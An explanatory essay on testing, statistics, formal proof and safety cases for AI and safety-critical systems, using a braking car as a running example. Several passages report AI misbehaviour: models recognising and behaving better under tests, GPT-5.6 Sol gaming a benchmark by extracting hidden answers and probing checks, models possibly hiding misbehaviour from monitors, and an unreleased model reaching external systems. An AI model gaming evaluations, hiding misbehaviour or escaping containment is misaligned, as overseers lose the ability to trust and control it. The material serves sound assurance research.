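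Tighter permissions reduce this risk but can't remove it, because a permission broad enough for useful work usually allows some harmful uses too. As Metz notes, an application's designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

The camera network in the braking car needs permission only to send the controller a distance. If it reports 40 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car crashes, even though the network never accessed the controller's memory and the kernel enforced every rule.

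## What can testing and statistics establish?

Nobody has proved how accurately the braking car's network judges distances on real roads, so its maker has to test the car on the road. Suppose the car meets 300 obstacles on test drives and stops for all of them. The maker can then put a likely upper limit on how often the car fails to stop, but the result doesn't prove that it always stops.

Let p be the probability that the car fails to stop for any one obstacle. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A car with a high p would probably have failed at least once, so statisticians usually reject every value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

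(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For a car that makes 300 stops without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

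Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider it reasonable that airliners are required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. If a critical system just meets this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

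By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 × 10^9 hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to support this claim. Running 1,000 copies continuously would reduce that to about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour flight. Waiting for even one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that testers rarely have more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

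Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could shorten the test by measuring how reliability improves as bugs are fixed and extrapolating. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

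Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require as much testing as before.

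Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no previous knowledge of a program should expect. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours but only a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. An observer with other evidence can be more confident. But if the observer believes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably run for a million, nearly all of that belief must come from the other evidence.

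Simulation now makes long tests much faster. With 10,000 computers, each simulating driving at 100 times real speed, the braking car's maker could complete 3 × 10^9 hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument and accept that simulation has relaxed the old limit on testing time. But the result depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges each run are trustworthy. For example, if the simulator draws low sun wrongly, longer tests will repeat the mistake.

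They also explain that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that someone can feasibly collect. They never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other writers often credit them with one.

### How AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three requires trials that are independent, have the same probability of failure, and are drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. These requirements are hard to meet for ordinary software, and AI makes several of them harder.

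Ten images of the same obstacle taken in one second are not ten independent trials, because a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next wrong too. Updating the network also changes p, and a repair may introduce a worse fault, so the maker can't simply add the old version's failure-free hours to the new version's.

The failure rate also depends on the conditions of use, which can differ from those in the test. Suppose the car fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies that occur in low sun and in no others. If 1% of the test emergencies occur in low sun, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A buyer in northern Norway who meets low sun in 10% of emergencies faces a rate of one in 10,000 with the same car.

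An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to only one ordinary prompt in ten million, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every day and publish it. The failure rate for ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbot will withstand an attack.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a car, might behave better because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models working for real users. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test.

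The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Small differences between models may mean little, because the choice of questions could change a score by up to 0.08.

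A model might have the ability these scores measure without acting on it. But Li and colleagues cite several signs that awareness of tests matters in practice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In other experiments, researchers altered the signals inside a model that represent awareness of a test, and its safety-related behaviour changed.

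Models may detect a test even when their output never mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 3,000 tests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one harmful action in 1,000. But if the model recognised 2,700 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are informative, and the bound rises to one in 100. If this was true of all 3,000, the tests establish nothing about its behaviour in use. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests were affected in this way.

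### A score that depends on the definition of cheating

What counts as a success can also be unclear. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

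| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Each confidence interval accounts for chance in the results but not for uncertainty about how to score them, so even a much larger set of tasks wouldn't settle which row is right. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

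METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. If future models misbehave much less often, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A record with no observed failures, which the rule of three requires, could then mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour.

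### Randomised smoothing

Some methods combine a mathematical theorem with a sample of tests. Randomised smoothing gives a statistical version of the local robustness that verifiers prove. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

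R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the combined answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it. For p = 0.99 this is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5

R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows one number to go from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 1.8 million numbers in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, each number can change by less than a quarter of one level on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

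The theorem is exact, but the program has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose a small first batch suggests that the obstacle is "closer than 30 metres", and 300 new noisy copies all produce the same answer. By the rule of three, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, so the radius of 1.16 holds with the same confidence. If 30,000 copies all produced that answer, the radius would grow only to about 1.86. The trials are independent here because a computer draws the noise.

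This method works for networks that are too large for most verifiers, since it only requires running them. But the guarantee applies to the combined answer, not to the original network's answer on a single image. Running a network 300 times for every image is slow, and heavy noise reduces accuracy. As with a proof of local robustness, a stable answer may still be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

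Conformal prediction addresses accuracy directly. It turns a single estimate into a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For the braking car, it could work like this:

1. The maker collects 999 images that played no part in training and measures the true distance in each.
2. A program calculates the network's error on every image and sorts the errors by size.
3. It takes the 990th smallest error, say 2.4 metres.
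4. For each new image, the car reports the network's estimate plus or minus 2.4 metres.

The new range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 99%. The reason is that the new image's error is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the smallest 990. In general, with n images and a permitted failure rate α, the program takes the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

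Pr(truth lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, although a bad one will produce ranges too wide to be useful. The only assumption is that the old and new images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent images from the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive frames of a video generally aren't, and neither are summer images followed by a winter one.

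The 99% is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of images have low sun, the range could contain the true value every time in other light but only 80% of the time in low sun, and the average would still be 99% (0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80%). This guarantee cannot replace the error bound in the original braking proof, because that bound must always hold.

### Falsification

Falsification starts with a formal property, as a proof does, but searches for a violation. Random testing does not distinguish one pass from another, whereas a directed search uses the scores described earlier for temporal formulas to identify tests that nearly failed and to choose the next test.

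Suppose the car must always stay more than 1 metre from the obstacle. In a simulation with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, the car stops 6 metres away and scores +5. At 20 degrees the score is +2.5, and at 10 degrees it is +0.4. The search program therefore tries lower angles, and at 7 degrees the car stops 0.7 metres away, for a score of −0.3. The program has found a failure in four simulations, while random testing might have taken thousands.

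A failure found by the search certainly occurs in the simulator, and engineers can try to reproduce it on a test track. But if the search finds nothing, even the rule of three doesn't apply, because the program chose its tests deliberately instead of drawing them from the conditions of use. The search also works best when the score falls gradually as the tests get closer to danger. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often fails only on a specific combination of events that isn't obvious, and that similar cases give no sign of the failure.

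### Four kinds of evidence

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, describes what different kinds of analysis can offer. The table combines the report's categories with the methods above.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | Proof of local robustness | No input in the stated set violates the property | Hard to obtain for large networks, and depends on assumptions about the environment |
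| Probabilistic guarantee | Randomised smoothing, conformal prediction | The property holds with a stated probability or at a stated level of confidence | May miss rare events, and can fail when conditions change |
| Counterexample | Falsification, or a verifier that finds a violation | The system violates the property in a particular case | A search that finds none doesn't show that none exists |
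| Runtime check | Monitors and guards | Whether the system is keeping the property during this run | The true answer is often unavailable while the system runs |

According to the report, ordinary testing does not provide these formal guarantees but is still crucial where failures have severe consequences. The report also notes that engineers find it hard to combine a probabilistic guarantee about an AI component with a traditional proof about the software around it.

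### What tests find that proofs miss

Tests are good at finding common failures that nobody expected, but poor at ruling out rare ones. If a fault affects one drive in 100, then 300 independent drives have a 95% chance of revealing it. A proof, by contrast, covers only the property that engineers specified, in the environment they described.

A few drives in the rain would show that the braking car needs 40 metres to stop, not 25, so the proof's assumption about grip is wrong. Complaints from test drivers that the car brakes violently for shadows would reveal a missing requirement. Once on sale, the car might brake because it mistakes a life-size photograph on the back of a bus for a real pedestrian. Other people's tests revealed problems in the unproved parts of verified compilers and distributed systems in much the same way.

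A verifier's counterexamples can also expose a bad specification, as they did for the collision-avoidance networks, but only when the flaw shows up in the verifier's model of the world. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to judge how much confidence a proof deserves.

The limits of testing also affect proofs whose assumptions rest on tests. Suppose the maker measures grip on 300 randomly chosen stretches of road and finds that the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second on all of them. By the rule of three, up to 1% of stretches may still be too slippery. The proof therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the car stops in time on at least 99% of stretches, provided that its other assumptions hold.

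The maker can add a margin for grip by designing for a much more slippery road than any it measured. A margin for the network's error is harder to justify, because a small change in the scene can cause a large change in its estimate.

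## When do engineering standards accept proof in place of tests?

Civil aviation has the clearest rules on when proof can replace tests. Airborne software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in late 2011. A supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace certain tests with formal analysis. They must still run the finished program on the real computer, and they must justify the proof tool and every assumption behind the proof.

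### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Under DO-178C, engineers turn the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for its software, then into low-level requirements for individual functions, then into source code, and then into executable code. They check each stage against the one before. The previous version, DO-178B, provided only for tests as a way to show that the executable code met its requirements.

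Suppose the braking car's controller had to follow these rules. A low-level requirement might be that a function commands full braking when the distance estimate is 30 metres or less, and no braking when it is more. A tester would try a few values, such as 10, 30 and 30.1 metres, while a proof would cover every value.

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough, so they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. This measure makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four activities that replace it:

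1. Engineers prove each requirement in full and justify the assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. A failed camera might send the controller "not a number", a special value that is neither above 30 nor below it. This check would reveal that nobody had decided what the car should do.
3. They check that outputs depend only on the intended inputs. The braking command should not depend on the radio's volume.
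4. They look for code that corresponds to no requirement, using review instead of proof.

No formal method can find every missing requirement. This limit is serious because, according to Moy and Ledinot, the errors found in systems in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code.

The proof method must also meet conditions, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while DO-333 was still a draft. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the analysis must be sound, and engineers must describe and justify every assumption. Someone must also review whether each formula faithfully expresses the requirement written in ordinary language. If the proof is about source code, engineers must show that the property still holds in the executable code. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage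 Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a trial of technology that verifies the executable code directly.

Manufacturers generally have to qualify a proof tool by showing it is dependable enough for its results to count as evidence. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, such tools had rarely been qualified before NASA commissioned a study of the problem in 2014. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains that qualification under DO-178B meant running the tool on representative cases and checking its answers. Confidence in such a proof therefore depends partly on tests of the tool that produced it.

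Some tests of the aircraft software always remain, and Souyris and colleagues give two reasons. Engineers have to see the software work with the actual hardware. Software tests also reveal defects in the computer itself, which is often new on a new aircraft. A proof about the source code would not find a hardware defect such as a faulty memory chip.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Since 2002, Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests, which check one function at a time. An engineer writes the requirements for each function as formulas, a programmer writes the function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies the formulas. Airbus has applied this "unit proof" to parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

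Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks on the compiler's output. The main saving comes during maintenance, when engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. They give no figure for the saving, and the account comes partly from Airbus itself.

Unit proof misses mistakes in how functions fit together. If one function returns a distance in feet and the programmer of another assumed metres, each function may pass its own proof. Airbus therefore still tests the assembled software against its high-level requirements.

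*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) describes a later Airbus process in which engineers write each low-level requirement once, in a formal language, and then choose proof or testing for each function. In a small example from real avionics software, proof could handle about 90% of the code, and about 90% of those proofs ran automatically once engineers supplied some facts about the loops. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but had not achieved this. The team was confident of a 50% productivity gain on its first two projects, but did not yet have firm measurements.

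Engineers at Dassault Aviation used proof to check that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions inside the flight-control software of Falcon business jets. Setting up the analysis took about a month of one person's work, as much as a single manual check. The proof therefore saved no time on the first release, but it saved about a month of work on each later one.

### What carries over to machine learning

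A manufacturer can use the same methods for the program that runs a neural network, because multiplying inputs by weights is a calculation with an exact specification. It can also apply the rules on soundness, assumptions and the compiler to a proof about the network itself. But the rest of DO-178C depends on requirements that engineers can trace to pieces of code, and no one can say which requirement a given weight serves. Testers learn little from structural coverage, since the program may run every line to process a single image. Engineers also cannot show that the requirements are complete, because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image.

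Standards bodies have responded by adding rules about data and conditions of use. The standard most directly concerned with proof, ISO/IEC 24029-2, was published in 2023 and sets out how to choose and apply formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. Users have to state the property they are assessing and the range of inputs it covers. The properties include stability (whether the answer stays the same across that range) and reachability (which outputs or states the network can lead to). The standard does not set how robust a network must be for a car or an aircraft to be safe.

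In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper that is not binding. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep separate data for the final test. They must also show that performance carries over to new data and that small input changes don't cause large output changes. Formal methods are one possible way to show the latter. In November 2025 EASA put a more formal set of specifications out for consultation.

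ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It was still a draft in 2025. It covers setting requirements for the learned component and its data, training the model, and providing evidence that the model behaves the same once engineers install it on the aircraft's computer. It applies only to models that finish learning before they enter service.

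A manufacturer can also leave the network unproved and guard it, the approach behind ASTM F3269.

### A safety case for the braking car

When no single method covers the whole system, engineers can combine proofs with other evidence in a safety case, which gives the authorities grounds for what Tate calls assurance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its usual parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also records doubts and how the engineers answered them.

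Suppose the maker of the braking car wants to establish this claim: on dry roads in daylight, at up to 72 km/h, the car stops before a stationary obstacle on at least 499 of every 500 approaches, provided that the obstacle is more than 25 metres away at the first reading. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if its distance error is at most 3 metres and it can slow by 8 metres per second every second | Mathematical proof | The installed program may differ from the one in the proof | Unit proof, a verified compiler and tests on the car's own computer |
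| The car can slow that quickly on dry roads | 3,000 successful braking tests at randomly chosen places | The test cars had new tyres | The maker repeats the tests with worn tyres |
| The distance error stays within 3 metres throughout an approach | 3,000 randomly chosen approaches without a larger error | Few of the approaches had low sun | The maker excludes low sun from the claim and switches the function off in those conditions |
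| The test results still apply after the car goes on sale | Reports from customers' cars | Crashes may be too rare to reveal a change | The cars also report near misses |

By the rule of three, each set of 3,000 tests puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The proof shows that the car can hit the obstacle only if its brakes or its distance estimates fall short. The chance that at least one does is no more than

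1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/500

This holds even if the two failures tend to occur together. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the maker can be only 90% confident that both are right. One failure in 500 would also be far too many for a car on public roads. The proof removes any doubt about the braking rule, but the tests still limit how strong the overall claim can be.

Field data can reveal a broken assumption before anyone is hurt. Suppose a customer's car begins to brake when the network estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away. The car travels another 25 metres and stops, and its parking sensors then measure a gap of 1 metre. The obstacle was therefore 26 metres away when braking began, so the estimate was wrong by 4 metres. The car stopped safely, but the error exceeded the 3-metre bound, so the maker should withdraw the claim until it understands why.

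### How sure is sure enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine confidence in a case with test results. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. Even under the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 5%, the program has about a 96% chance of running for another 10,000 hours without failing. With only the 1,000 hours as evidence, the chance would be 1,000/11,000, or about 9%.

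Almost all of the difference comes from the initial 95%, so the calculation is reliable only if the engineers have good reasons for that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can justify it with conventional methods for ordinary software, but perhaps not for machine learning.

The same method lets a manufacturer build confidence in stages. In its first year, a new system may need to run safely for only 100,000 hours across a small fleet, which would require about 10,000 hours of testing beforehand. If there are no failures that year, the manufacturer can justify a larger fleet the next year.

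Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, a case should be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have looked hard enough to be confident that no credible new information would overturn the decision. They record each possible objection as a "defeater", then must refute it, change the system or the claim, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. For the braking car, the lack of tests in low sun is a defeater, and the maker answers it by narrowing the claim. Assessors also ask whether the conclusion follows logically from the supporting claims, and whether the evidence would look different if a claim were false.

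These checks respond to a long-standing criticism. Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 27 versions of a program, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous.

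One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

The review nevertheless recommended improving safety cases instead of abolishing them, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to change how people approached them. Defenders of safety cases add that bias can affect any assessment, including a tester's choice of tests, and that a written argument at least lets an outsider see what is missing. Defeaters also give reviewers the task Leveson wanted to give engineers. But a team can list only weak objections and refute them all, so using defeaters as a remedy depends on reviewers who gain nothing from approval.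 There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases, with or without defeaters, make systems safer.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional case fits modern AI badly. Aircraft engineers specify what a system should do and then build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A company may also rely on another firm's model, which can change without notice and invalidate the evidence. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers argue that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces. That argument is weak if nobody ever assessed the old process.

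Their templates are meant to deal with these problems, and their example is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Formal methods are one of the seven kinds of evidence they list. The others include experiments, expert judgement, field data and studies of a model's internal mechanisms.

Proof has almost no role in supporting some claims about frontier models. One existing template is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The evidence comes from testing whether the model fails difficult tasks. Once a model can carry out such attacks, the argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show that safeguards will contain the model.

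Containment can matter before a model's release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to *deploy* in a given context. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case covering only deployment would have come too late for either the tests or the training.

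A safety case for such a training run would need at least three supporting claims, and proof would help with them to very different degrees:

- The model's tools can connect only to approved addresses. Engineers could prove this about the isolation software, assuming that all traffic passes through it and that the hardware works as described.
- Monitors will detect an attempted escape in time to stop it. The developer could stage escape attempts and count how many the monitors catch, but a model might find a method that nobody staged.
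- The model is unlikely to try. The evidence would come mainly from tests of its behaviour, and is weaker if the model can recognise a test.

Even the claim about addresses needs more than a proof. If an approved server forwards requests to the wider internet, the model could reach it without connecting to any forbidden address. Someone has to examine what each approved server does, and again whenever it changes.

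## Could proof become the main evidence that advanced AI is safe?

In the safety case for training a frontier model, a proof could support the claim about the isolation software, but tests and monitoring had to support the other claims. Some researchers want proof to be the main evidence that advanced AI is safe. Their critics doubt that anyone can describe the world accurately enough for such a proof. Computer scientists had much the same dispute about ordinary programs decades ago.

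### The dispute over program proofs

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read its proof, teach it, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, not merely because someone has written down a proof. This scrutiny tends to expose mistakes. A proof about a program doesn't get it, because the proof is long and dull, it concerns a single program, and programmers may have to redo it whenever they change the code. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such a proof could not give people as much confidence as a mathematical proof does.

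Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, dismissed an early version of De Millo and colleagues' paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Defenders of verification also made the practical point that a computer can check a tedious proof. That point is stronger now, since Lean can check proofs with millions of lines that nobody will ever read. But Lean can't check whether a specification matches what people meant, and De Millo and colleagues had also warned that the specifications of real systems would be long and complicated. The trusted specifications behind the proof about Signal's library still need the scrutiny that mathematicians give a theorem.

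The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). An algorithm is a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. A proof can show what the computer will do if its parts behave as described, but only observation can show that they do.

The article provoked angry replies, including a joint letter in which ten computer scientists objected that Fetzer had attacked a parody. People who verified programs, they said, had never claimed absolute certainty about physical machines. The two sides agreed on this point more than their tone suggested. Fetzer's argument defeats only the claim that a proof is enough by itself. A proof about the braking car is still useful, even though someone has to measure the grip of its tyres.

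### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) come close to claiming that proof could become the main evidence of safety. They call provable safety "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that an AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people don't have to understand the AI. Instead, they can require it to prove that each action it recommends obeys rules they have written. A simple program would check the proof, and specially designed hardware would block anything that lacked one.

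Finding such a proof might take superhuman ability, but checking it is easy. The checker can reject every action that comes without a valid proof, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. If the rules and the model behind the proof are right, even a far more intelligent system can't get a forbidden action past the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their proof-based approach is the only path that *guarantees* safe AGI. This claim is weaker than it seems. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the claim is almost true by definition, and it leaves open whether testing, monitoring and tight permissions could make an AI safe without one. They answer that a world that happens to turn out safe is very different from one in which people had excellent reasons to expect safety.

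### Specification, world model and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Wing and Seshia. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- The world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output.
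- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

In Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P, E is the world model and P is the safety specification. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally deliberate about how much risk to accept.

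The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never breaks a rule, a proved upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of that limit which is certain to approach the right value as the verifier does more computing. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
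| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches for failures and uses each answer to choose the next test | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

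Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a test can stop after a limited time and report how much it has not covered. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, for example by modeling a sensor very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit.

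Suppose the limit is one in a million. If the verifier proves that the risk of a sequence is at most one in ten million, the machine makes it. If the verifier can prove only that the risk is at most one in a thousand, the machine does not make it, although the sequence may be harmless. If the world model leaves out one of the ways a protein can cause disease, the verifier may approve a dangerous sequence even though its proof is valid.

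Dalrymple and colleagues give two main reasons for attempting this. First, tests can miss failures that attackers later find. Users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Second, theory has improved engineering before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of structures later cut that rate to below 0.4%. The comparison supports using mathematical models more than relying on proof, because bridge engineers also test materials, add generous safety margins and inspect what they have built.

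### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) revives Fetzer's objection. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. Dickson expects proofs about AI to be limited in the same way, with guarantees only about "severely simplified" versions of the world.

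Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would require a simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. When scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, enough to fill more than a thousand ordinary laptops.

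Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without specifying the temperature. The braking car's 3-metre error bound works the same way.

This is a good answer to the objection about data when engineers can find a range that is both safe and narrow enough to be useful. It doesn't fully answer Fetzer's point, because someone still has to show that the range is right. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to beat most people. But she acknowledges that nobody had a certified limit on the error of that approximation. The robot is evidence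 that simple models can be useful, but a guarantee would require such a limit.

Her other defence is to monitor the system in use and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model. This suits a car, which can slow down when the road is slippery, but is little help with a DNA sequence, because the first observation that contradicts the model might be an outbreak.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any AI able to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

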